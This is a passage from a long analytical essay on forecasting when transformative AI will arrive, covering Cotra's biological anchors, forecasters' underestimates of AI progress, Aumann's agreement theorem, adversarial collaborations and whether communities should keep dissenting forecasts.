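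Cotra first needed to know how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she looked to biology. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in its first thirty years or so. That might be enough if training an AI is as efficient as raising a person. If developers instead have to repeat the work of evolution, they might need as much computation as the nervous systems of all our ancestors performed, which is about 10⁴¹ operations, or 10¹⁷ times as many. Her other anchors lie between these two.

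| Anchor | What training would take | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as a brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
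| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation evolution used | 10% |

Slow feedback matters because a system that has to act for a month before it finds out how well it did needs far more computation for each lesson. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra reserved the last 10% of her probability for the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

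She then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce the computing needed, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much developers would spend. The chance of arrival by a given year is the chance that developers can afford enough computing by then. *Biological Anchors*, a summary in Scott Alexander's newsletter Astral Codex Ten, puts this chance at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra warned that many of her numbers were still changing, and asked people not to post the main charts on social media.

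### The trend she got wrong

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, compares these projections with later events. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing, so she more or less foresaw the huge data centres of the past few years. But she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Tom Davidson, who later built another model at Open Philanthropy, made the same mistake. Cotra had acknowledged this weak point, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

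If algorithms improve by 30% a year, they take 26 years to cut the computation needed by a factor of a thousand, compared with a little over six years at 200%. As a simplified example of how this affects a forecast, suppose the amount of computation developers can buy doubles every year, and three forecasters disagree about how much more computation transformative AI will need than today's largest training run.

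| Computation needed, compared with today's largest training run | Wait if algorithms improve by 30% a year | Wait if they improve by 200% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand times as much | 10 years | 5 years |
| 100 million times as much | 19 years | 10 years |
| 1 trillion times as much | 29 years | 15 years |

If all three forecasters assume 30%, each expects to wait almost twice as long as they would with the right figure, even though their forecasts span nearly twenty years and look healthily diverse. If the middle estimate of the computation is correct, the average forecast is nine years too late. The first forecaster gets the date about right only because two errors cancel out.

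### Objections at the time, and Cotra's revisions

Kokotajlo thought Cotra's report was the best thing written on AI timelines, but that it substantially overestimated the computation needed. When he replaced her settings with ones he found more plausible, he got a median of around 2030. In a comment on the draft, he advised people to derive all their timelines from variations on her model rather than average it with other methods. This didn't commit them to her dates, since they could change any setting. But if everyone had followed his advice, those who kept her algorithm setting would all have made the same error.

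Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He later summarized his reply to Cotra as saying that neither of them knew the date and her premises were clearly false, but that if he had to name a direction, her timelines were too long. He also complained that if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, people are probably choosing settings to match a date they already had. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions.

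The commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* who had built his own simple model also proposed testing the anchors by using them to "predict" when AI would match the parts of the brain that handle vision or language, which it had already largely done. He thought these predictions would overestimate the computation needed by orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo found this plausible but wanted to see someone work it out.

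In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020, mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, which gives several very different anchors a share of the weight. If the anchors are rival theories and only one can be right, mixing them is reasonable and gives a very wide forecast. But separate measurements of one quantity should narrow the forecast. For example, two estimates that are six powers of ten apart, each with a standard deviation of three powers of ten, have a standard deviation of 4.2 powers when mixed and 2.1 when combined as independent measurements.

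Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Karnofsky, 2021) as a way to set rough limits on when advanced AI would arrive. But people who wanted one number from the report usually took the median.

Cotra soon moved her own forecast earlier. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative, thought training with quick feedback might be enough to produce it, and was surprised by how fast AI had improved. She also listed reasons for later dates, including regulation and the enormous investment required.

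Her median moved more than ten years earlier, but her probability of arrival by 2050 rose only from just under 50% to 60%, and part of that rise came from the lower bar. She has continued to find her near-term forecasts too cautious. In early 2026, by then working at METR, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software engineering forecasts she had made on 14 January for the whole year already seemed much too conservative.

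### How far other forecasts moved

In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task barely changed over six years, then changed a lot in the following year.

| Survey | Respondents | Year by which the pooled answers gave even odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 1 year earlier |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |

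OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. The answers also depended heavily on the wording. When the 2023 survey asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every task, the date was 69 years later, at 2116. The occupation date had been 2164 a year before. Researchers whose answers differ that much on such similar milestones probably don't have firm views on either.

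The average forecast on Metaculus of the wait for AGI fell further still, from about fifty years to about five, over a period of five years. Only five years of that drop came from time passing, so the expected date moved about forty years earlier. People who expect AI late have also shortened their forecasts. In his essay for Forethought, Ord cites Helen Toner's observation that many people who now defend "long" timelines expect human-level AI in ten to twenty years, which used to count as "short".

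A reasonable forecast can still shift a lot if the new evidence is surprising. But forecasters who follow the rules of probability can't expect their forecasts to move in a particular direction, or they would change them now. This limits how often big shifts should happen. Suppose a community gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030. Its later probabilities have to average 10%, so the chance that new evidence will ever raise them to 50% is at most 0.1/0.5, or 20%. If they do reach 50%, the evidence may have been surprising, but the community should also suspect that 10% was too low.

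Ben Garfinkel made a related argument about an earlier shift in the opposite direction. Around 2020, he recalled that a few years before, many effective altruists who worried about the long-term future had thought short timelines more likely than not, but had since become less confident. He didn't think new evidence could fully explain the change, since the only notable evidence for long timelines was that AGI still hadn't arrived. He concluded that people must have made a mistake, either in their original view or, more recently, in moving away from it. Now that forecasts have swung back, the more recent mistake looks more likely than it did. However, another researcher who had been there didn't remember such a shift, and thought that people with different views had joined rather than that individuals had changed their minds.

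### What the superforecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. It recruited 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 80 experts on AI and other possible threats to humanity. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments, but the two groups still disagreed about AI risk at the end.

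Four of the questions had answers by 2025. Three were about AI systems' scores on standard tests by June 2025, and the fourth was about whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of that year. The institute then calculated the probability each group had given to what happened.

| What happened | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance domain experts gave it |
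|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' figure for the Olympiad may be a little too low. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) points out that the original tournament report put their 5th percentile at 2025, which implies a chance of at least 5%. But even people who worried about AI were surprised. The same discussion gives Paul Christiano's forecast as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%.

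These four misses, like the state polling errors in 2016, were closer to one mistake than to four independent ones, because anyone who underestimates how fast AI improves in general will underestimate its progress on every test.

The superforecasters also underestimated how much training would cost. According to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, they expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Asked in 2023 whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had cost more. Cotra, whose forecast people now criticize for being too late, had predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025.

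The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent test results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress.

### Why averaging did not help

Giving the superforecasters and experts equal weight puts the chance of Olympiad gold at about 5.5%, which is better than the superforecasters' forecast but worse than the experts'. No choice of weights could have raised the average above the experts' 8.6%. Some people who combine forecasts deliberately push the average away from 50%, on the theory that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. Doing that here would have made the average less accurate. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 5.5% into 0.3%.

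More forecasters wouldn't have helped much either, since other groups were making the same mistake. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of the best score on MATH in the middle of 2022. The forecasters expected about 13%, but the actual score was 50%. That result was public by July 2022, while the tournament was still running.

Forecasters outside this consensus erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that events in 2025 had moved more slowly than the scenario predicted. At that pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Averaging works when errors fall on both sides of the truth, as they did for the superforecasters and AI 2027. One commenter suggests that Metaculus did better than the superforecasters because so many of its users work on AI or worry about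 it. These users may be biased, but their bias differs from the superforecasters'.

### Were the forecasts of arrival too late?

Nobody can score a forecast of transformative AI until it arrives. The median of 2030 that Kokotajlo got from Cotra's model will be closer than her 2052 if transformative AI arrives before 2041, and further off if it arrives later. One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* still considers a median of about 2050 reasonable for AI that makes the economy grow by 20–30% a year, though their own median is 2045.

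Forecasters can also underestimate AI's test results and still be right about when advanced AI will arrive. AI might win at the Olympiad years before it can run a company, and someone who underestimated its mathematics may have judged the remaining obstacles correctly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists AI's continuing difficulty in running a business alongside its fast-growing revenue and a breakthrough in mathematics, and gives four reasons why long timelines are still possible. The evidence so far shows that most forecasters underestimated the progress of the early 2020s, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that their arrival dates were too late.

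### Did anyone start late?

There is little evidence of actual harm. No major funder or government seems to have said publicly that it started work on AI risk late because it expected to have more time. One of the clearest admissions comes from an individual researcher who thought they had more time to prepare and so put off working full-time on AI safety. Academic colleagues also disapproved of the idea that simply scaling up AI systems might lead to AGI, which made it harder for the researcher to feel what some of their own beliefs implied. Other people probably delayed for the same reason, but nobody has counted them.

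Yudkowsky goes much further in his 2025 post, accusing Open Philanthropy of letting its late dates and low risk estimates control its spending, and of promoting them at the expense of better ones. He says its staff told him that Cotra's report was representative of the views it would use to judge his institute's applications. He also says that in its contest for essays that might change its mind, all the prize money went to arguments for later arrival or lower risk. He invited insiders to contradict him.

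One of several people who replied to Yudkowsky wrote that many Open Philanthropy staff had median estimates less than thirty years away. As far as this person could tell, most AI safety funding was aimed at scenarios with earlier arrival and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, because staff thought they could do more good in them. Open Philanthropy had also taken up the subject well before Cotra's 2020 report, so the report's median can't have delayed that decision. Karnofsky had already written in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that he had changed his mind about the risks of advanced AI. Neither side breaks down grants by arrival date, so the evidence is mainly people's recollections.

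The insiders' reply is plausible because a funder whose median forecast is late can still prepare for early arrival. The square-root model from the section on dividing effort roughly shows how much this helps. Suppose leverage is twice as high if AI comes early, and a funder gives early arrival a 10% chance when the evidence justifies 40%.

| Funder's choice | Share of effort on early arrival | Value of the effort |
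|---|---|---|
| Best split with the right probability (40%) | 64% | 1.00 |
| Best split with the wrong probability (10%) | 5% | 0.76 |
| Everything on late arrival, the likelier case | 0% | 0.60 |

The funder loses about a quarter of the possible value by using the wrong forecast. It loses 40% by planning only for the likelier period, even though the two plans differ only by the first 5% of effort on early arrival. If Open Philanthropy gave early arrival much more than its probability alone would justify, it lost less than its published median suggests.

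Late forecasts also seem a poor explanation for governments' slowness. In 2017, Finland's foreign ministry published a paper on existential risk, written with researchers in Oxford, that cited a survey in which AI experts' median date for human-level AI was 2040. This was earlier than the date in any of the three surveys by Grace and colleagues. Most governments did little for years even though they could read that AI might arrive within a few decades, so an earlier date might not have persuaded them.

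### Did people who expected AI sooner change what others did?

Plenty of people expected AI sooner. In 2017, eight staff members at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew their probability distributions for AGI without seeing one another's. According to the organiser, apparently Toby Ord, their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, eighteen years before the date Cotra published in 2020.

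Some people close to Open Philanthropy held similar views. In a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, one commenter recalls that close advisers to its staff had timelines of ten to twenty years in 2017. Another says its advisers made unusually large investment returns by betting on faster progress than the markets expected. If most of its safety funding was indeed aimed at early arrival, such advisers probably helped direct it there. Outside critics had less influence. Yudkowsky thinks his long public attack on Cotra's method had roughly no effect on Open Philanthropy.

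But much of this dissent was private. One person remembers a confidential talk in 2018 where people Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers took short timelines seriously and asked the audience not to repeat what they said. They feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. Some of the dissent was also published late. Davidson had the basic version of his model, which pointed to faster progress than Cotra's, by December 2021. He spent a year improving and checking it, and it came out two months after ChatGPT.

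This kind of disagreement could help a funder whose staff heard it. It did little for a student choosing a career in 2020, because the student could read Cotra's median but not the forecasts people had shared confidentially.

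## Should a community share one broad forecast or keep its disagreements?

A student may not need to hear from dissenters if every forecaster she reads has already taken them into account. Toby Ord recommends something close to this in his essay for Forethought. He thinks that when informed people keep disagreeing about when transformative AI will arrive, nearly all of them should hold wide forecasts, and that "short" and "long" timelines are both mistakes. If everyone followed his advice, most of the disagreement between forecasters would become uncertainty within each person's forecast.

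### Ord's argument

Ord's first reason concerns epistemic peers, people as well informed as you and as good at judging the evidence. When two peers disagree, each sees things more clearly about half the time. So someone whose narrow forecast excludes her peers' dates gives almost no chance to something that happens often. Many peers also work in other fields and bring evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge.

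His second reason is that many forecasters, even Kokotajlo, already have wide forecasts. One exception is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thought in February 2025 that AI resembling a country of geniuses might arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030.

An example shows how much a peer's view can widen a forecast. Suppose a researcher expects advanced AI in 2030 with a standard deviation of 3 years, and a peer expects it in 2045 with a standard deviation of 6 years. Both forecasts follow a bell curve. The researcher then asks how likely the peer's forecast is to be the right one to use.

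| Weight she gives the peer's forecast | Average date | Standard deviation | Chance of arrival after 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2030 | 3 years | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 2031.5 | 5.7 years | 8% |
| 50% | 2037.5 | 8.9 years | 40% |

Even a 10% weight nearly doubles the width of her forecast. Ord's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the two being exact equals.

This result does depend on treating the forecasts as rivals, the same choice that David Roodman raised about Cotra's anchors. If the researcher instead treated them as two independent measurements of one date, she would combine them into 2033 with a standard deviation of 2.7 years, which is narrower than either. But two measurements that precise would differ by 15 years or more only about one time in forty, which suggests that at least one forecaster has understated their uncertainty. It therefore also matters that the disagreement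 lasts, because if it disappears once people compare notes, they probably just had different information.

### Are the forecasters equally reliable, and are they independent?

Nobody has a track record of forecasting transformative AI, so reliability is hard to check. The closest available evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, on subjects from renewable energy to nuclear weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. On the four AI questions, however, the experts had assigned more than twice as much probability to the actual outcomes as the superforecasters had. The overall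 result could support treating the two groups as equally reliable, and the AI results could support trusting the experts more, but neither is much evidence about the reliability of forecasts for 2040.

A forecaster may also have a specific reason to discount a peer's forecast. Anyone who knew in 2021 that algorithms were improving much faster than 30% a year had good reason to distrust forecasts that assumed 30%, even those made by able people. Ord's argument is weakest in cases like this. But both sides of a long dispute usually believe they have found the other's mistake, and at most one side can be right about the date.

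The forecasters' views are probably not independent either. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, Clarke suspected that the community's dates come from about ten people. If so, a survey of its members is a poor guide to how much weight each date deserves.

Shared errors also mean the true date may lie outside the range of the community's forecasts. This strengthens Ord's conclusion, because it is a reason to hold a forecast wider than that range.

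### Why people who share priors can't agree to disagree

The best-known argument that informed people shouldn't go on disagreeing at all comes from the mathematician Robert Aumann. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people must give an event the same probability if they have the same prior and their current probabilities are *common knowledge*. Having the same prior means that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

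To prove this, suppose Ana and Ben share a prior, and it is common knowledge that Ana gives early arrival a 60% chance and Ben gives it 40%. In every situation their common knowledge leaves possible, Ana's information would lead her to say 60%, so the chance of early arrival across all those situations together is 60%. The same reasoning applied to Ben gives 40%. But a shared prior gives only one probability of early arrival across those situations, so Ana and Ben can't be in this position.

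They can know each other's numbers and still disagree, as another of Aumann's examples shows. Suppose there are four equally likely possibilities, and AI arrives early in the first and the fourth. The first is true. Ana knows only that it is the first or second, so she puts the chance of early arrival at 50%. Ben knows only that it isn't the fourth, so he puts it at one-third. Each can work out the other's number, but they still disagree because the numbers aren't common knowledge. Ben can't rule out the third possibility, and if it were true, Ana couldn't tell whether his number was one-third or 100%.

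If Ben says "one-third" aloud, the disagreement soon ends. Each now knows that the other has ruled out the fourth possibility. If the third possibility were true, Ana would realise that AI won't arrive early, and she would say 0%. She still says 50%, so Ben rules out the third possibility too and moves to 50%.

Two people may need to exchange estimates more than once before they agree. In Aumann's last example, each sees one toss of a coin that may be biased, and every degree of bias is equally likely beforehand. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, and the one who sees tails puts it at one-third. If they know that each saw a single toss, both move to one-half after sharing their estimates. But a person who has seen three heads in four tosses would also say two-thirds, so if neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, they may have to exchange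 revised estimates several times. Timelines are more like this second case, since someone who hears "2030" can't tell how much evidence the forecast is based on.

Agreement of this kind can move both people past their original estimates, which averaging those estimates could not do. If both people had seen heads, each would have started at two-thirds, and after sharing what they saw, both would say three-quarters. Similarly, two forecasters with separate reasons to expect AI early might both end up with an earlier date than either had at first.

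Cowen and Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), write that according to well-known theory, honest disagreement is impossible, though they add that Aumann's result needed many strong assumptions. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* expresses more doubt about applying the theorem to real disputes. It calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and notes that it can be hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge.

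Aumann himself remarked that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree heartily. He took this as some, though not conclusive, evidence against shared priors, because each person may suspect the other of a systematic bias, such as ignoring unwelcome information. People in AI safety have such suspicions. For example, one critic of Epoch AI thinks some of its forecasters convinced themselves that timelines are long because this let them work on exciting AI projects with a clear conscience.

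When two well-informed forecasters disagree, it is worth finding out which condition fails. If they have different information, they should share it. If they have different priors, Aumann saw little sense in reconciling their numbers.

### One message and one plan

There are also practical reasons to converge. Ord worries that a minister who hears a wide range of credible dates will pick the one he likes, as a mayor might ignore a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because it will probably stay quiet. Picking a convenient date is even easier if each expert names a different one. A shared forecast leaves ministers less room to choose, if it includes the early dates. One suggested wording is that leading forecasters can't rule out advanced AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040.

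A broad forecast is also harder to discredit than a single year, which matters if outsiders will hold the whole community responsible for it. But it may not influence anyone. One person who had been telling friends "between 2030 and 2040" found that most of them seemed to consider the answer uselessly vague.

Agreement can also protect a group from its most extreme member. Suppose ten organisations could each announce that AI will take over within a year. The announcement would do harm, but each organisation has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it wise. The chance that at least one makes the announcement is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. *The Unilateralist's Curse* points out that this problem disappears if everyone has the same estimate of the benefits. It adds that sufficiently rational people can avoid the problem without communicating, by allowing for the fact that whoever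 is keenest to act has probably overestimated the benefits. A careful bidder at an auction bids less than her own estimate of the item's value for the same reason.

Organisations can plan together without sharing a forecast. Those campaigning for the same law need to do so at the same time, but they only have to agree on the schedule. A group whose median forecast for advanced AI is 2040 can support a law for 2028 if it sees even a 10% chance that the law will be needed soon afterwards.

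### What is lost if everyone adopts the average

A detailed model of AI progress can take a year to build and check, as Tom Davidson's did. People seldom put that much work into an idea unless they take it seriously, and someone who defers to the average forecast has little reason to build one.

Suppose nine people have published independent forecasts, each typically off by eight years. A tenth person can adopt their average, which is typically off by 2.7 years, without doing any work. If she instead spends months making her own forecast, as good as each of the others, the average of all ten is typically off by 2.5 years. That is a small improvement for months of her work, though everyone else who uses the average benefits as much as she does. If the others also stop making their own forecasts and repeat the average, the average will no longer respond to new evidence.

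Some people in the field think that original work comes mainly from groups whose members share unusual assumptions. One of them praised Epoch AI for having its own intellectual culture, with long timelines, optimism about alignment and an expectation that economic growth will eventually explode. Its members could work out the implications of these ideas without justifying them in every conversation. He suspected that many people elsewhere had picked up their views on AGI through social networks and popular writing.

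Others doubted that more schools of thought would help, because some only add confusion. Groups can also find each other's mistakes only if they pay attention to each other. One person recalled that people at Epoch had reacted to his short timelines with something closer to disgust than curiosity. Another admitted that as he came to dislike the posts of one writer who had long timelines, he read fewer of them and read them less closely, so he might have misjudged them.

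People who agree on a conclusion can also criticise one another's reasons. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* had built his own model and had a low opinion of Cotra's computation estimates. Kokotajlo shared that opinion, but told the commenter that he hadn't argued enough for his model and shouldn't be satisfied just because they agreed on the conclusion.

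Much of the conflict with Ord's advice goes away if forecasters publish their independent impressions separately from the forecasts they act on. Someone can then build a model that points to 2029, defend it against critics, and still plan her life around a much wider forecast.

People also don't have to think a date is likely to prepare for it. A team can write an emergency plan for advanced AI arriving in 2028 while giving that date a 10% chance, just as engineers design a dam for a flood they don't expect to see. It is less clear that people can criticise a forecast they accept as effectively as one they really disagree with.

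### Does argument bring people together?

The evidence suggests that debate doesn't reliably lead people to agree, at least when they have already made up their minds. A community that wants to keep its disagreements therefore has little reason to limit debate among such people.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants in the five-month persuasion tournament changed their minds, even among the most active, despite its prizes. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

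Several participants blamed the format. One said that feedback on his forecasts often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details. He also said that most of his dozen teammates were anonymous. Another said he had often changed his mind in conversation but wasn't sure he had ever done so in a comment thread. Others mentioned team loyalty and dropouts. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

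The institute then tried again with fewer people and much more contact between them, in what psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it spent April and May 2023 trying to find out why they disagreed. They debated online, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side in which the two summarised each other's views. They also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes.

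The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent on the project | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of catastrophe at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median chance of catastrophe at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
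| Median year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small change in the concerned group. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had taken AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4 than they had expected. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result either, because each side summarised the other's best arguments well in a survey at the end.

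The last two rows of the table show that the two groups' disagreement about timelines depends heavily on the milestone. The groups gave nearly the same chance of very capable AI this century, but their dates for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart.

Events may not settle the dispute soon. One of the questions most likely to narrow it was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would reduce a typical gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to more general beliefs. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of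 many large mammals after humans arrived.

Each group also expected to learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues can't rule out conformity as the reason, but they think it's more likely that people would assume their peers had learned something surprising.

These were only 22 people, and the institute had picked them because they disagreed strongly. People with milder views might have moved more. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify either way. Many had come to understand when each theory holds, though hardly anyone gave up their own.

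The students in the Zurich experiment changed their estimates much more readily, but they had no settled opinion to defend. If people without settled opinions on timelines change their estimates as readily, newcomers are the most likely to converge without good reason, and they have the most to gain from seeing that experienced forecasters disagree.

### Can a community appoint its dissenters?

Some organisations have tried to ensure disagreement by making it someone's job. The best-known case followed Egypt and Syria's attack on Israel in October 1973. The day before the attack, Israeli military intelligence still considered war unlikely. Its analysts relied on the assumption, which became known as "the concept", that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't attack without Egypt.

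The concept came from good sources and had been right for some time. But in late 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided to go to war without waiting for the weapons. In the spring of 1973 Israel's army prepared for war although military intelligence thought an attack unlikely. No attack came, which made the analysts more confident. In early October a junior intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that an Egyptian exercise might be cover for an invasion, but his superior didn't pass the warning on.

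After an official inquiry, Israel strengthened the research departments of other agencies so that military intelligence would no longer be the only source of national assessments. Military intelligence also set up a small devil's advocate unit to argue against the prevailing view. The unit still existed when Hamas took Israel by surprise in October 2023, so appointing an official dissenter does not ensure that anyone will act on the dissent.

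Experiments suggest that assigned dissenters are less useful to a group than sincere ones. In work published in 2001 by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, people who faced a sincere dissenter thought more originally about the problem, while those who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held. In 2002, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey reported an experiment in which 201 employees and managers made a business decision in groups of three. Groups tended to look for information that supported the option they preferred. Appointing a devil's advocate reduced this tendency less than including someone who really preferred another option.

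These were brief exercises among people with little at stake, whereas a permanent unit can learn the subject and build a reputation. They still suggest that a funder can more easily pay people to prepare for a date they think unlikely than to find the flaws in a forecast they accept. An emergency plan will be just as useful if AI arrives on that date, even if the people who wrote it didn't expect it to. To find the flaws, a community needs people like Erdil and Kokotajlo, who sincerely disagree. It also needs to make sure that dissent reaches the people who make decisions, which Siman-Tov's never did.

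### Is more work on timelines worth the effort?

Some people think the community spends too much time debating when advanced AI will arrive. One campaigner for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI argues that the danger has been clearly too high and too close for at least two years, so people should work on solutions. A campaign for a pause makes sense whether advanced AI arrives in 2028 or 2038. On this view, a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile.

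The campaigner has also seen forecasts make people's decisions worse. Some drop projects that might do the most good in 2029, then spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse. They treat their median as a deadline after which nothing they do will matter, although their own forecast gives a 50% chance that AI arrives later. Talk of timelines can also frighten newcomers without giving them anything to do, and it lets outsiders quibble over dates instead of facing the evidence of danger.

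The main reply is that people do plan too much around a single median year, but that they do so because they misuse forecasts. Most people who will make important decisions about AI, including those in government, don't yet expect very powerful AI within ten years, and some of them have started paying attention because of careful forecasts. JD Vance, the American vice-president, has reportedly read *AI 2027*. A specific forecast can also help people who vaguely think AI is inevitable and they can only hope for the best. The campaigner agreed that not everyone knows enough to act, but preferred to persuade the public first and expected politicians to follow.

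Forecasts have changed some strategies. They affected Ord's view of whether to write another book and, if the insiders are right, Open Philanthropy's safety funding. Even a campaign for a pause has to choose between lobbying this year's legislators and spending five years building a movement, and the better choice depends partly on when advanced AI will arrive.

The value of more forecasting depends on how badly effort is divided now. If the benefit of work grows with the square root of effort, moving 5% of a community's people into forecasting reduces the good it does by about 2.5%. In the earlier examples, a community that splits its effort equally between three periods would gain only 4% from finding the best split, slightly more than it would lose by moving those people. The funder who gave early arrival a 10% chance when the evidence justified 40% would gain nearly a third.

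By the same standard, most revisions aren't worth following closely. METR's March 2026 correction moved some dates by a few months, which would hardly affect anyone's choice between a doctorate and a job. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 revision was much larger, and someone who trusts it has good reason to reconsider a five-year project.
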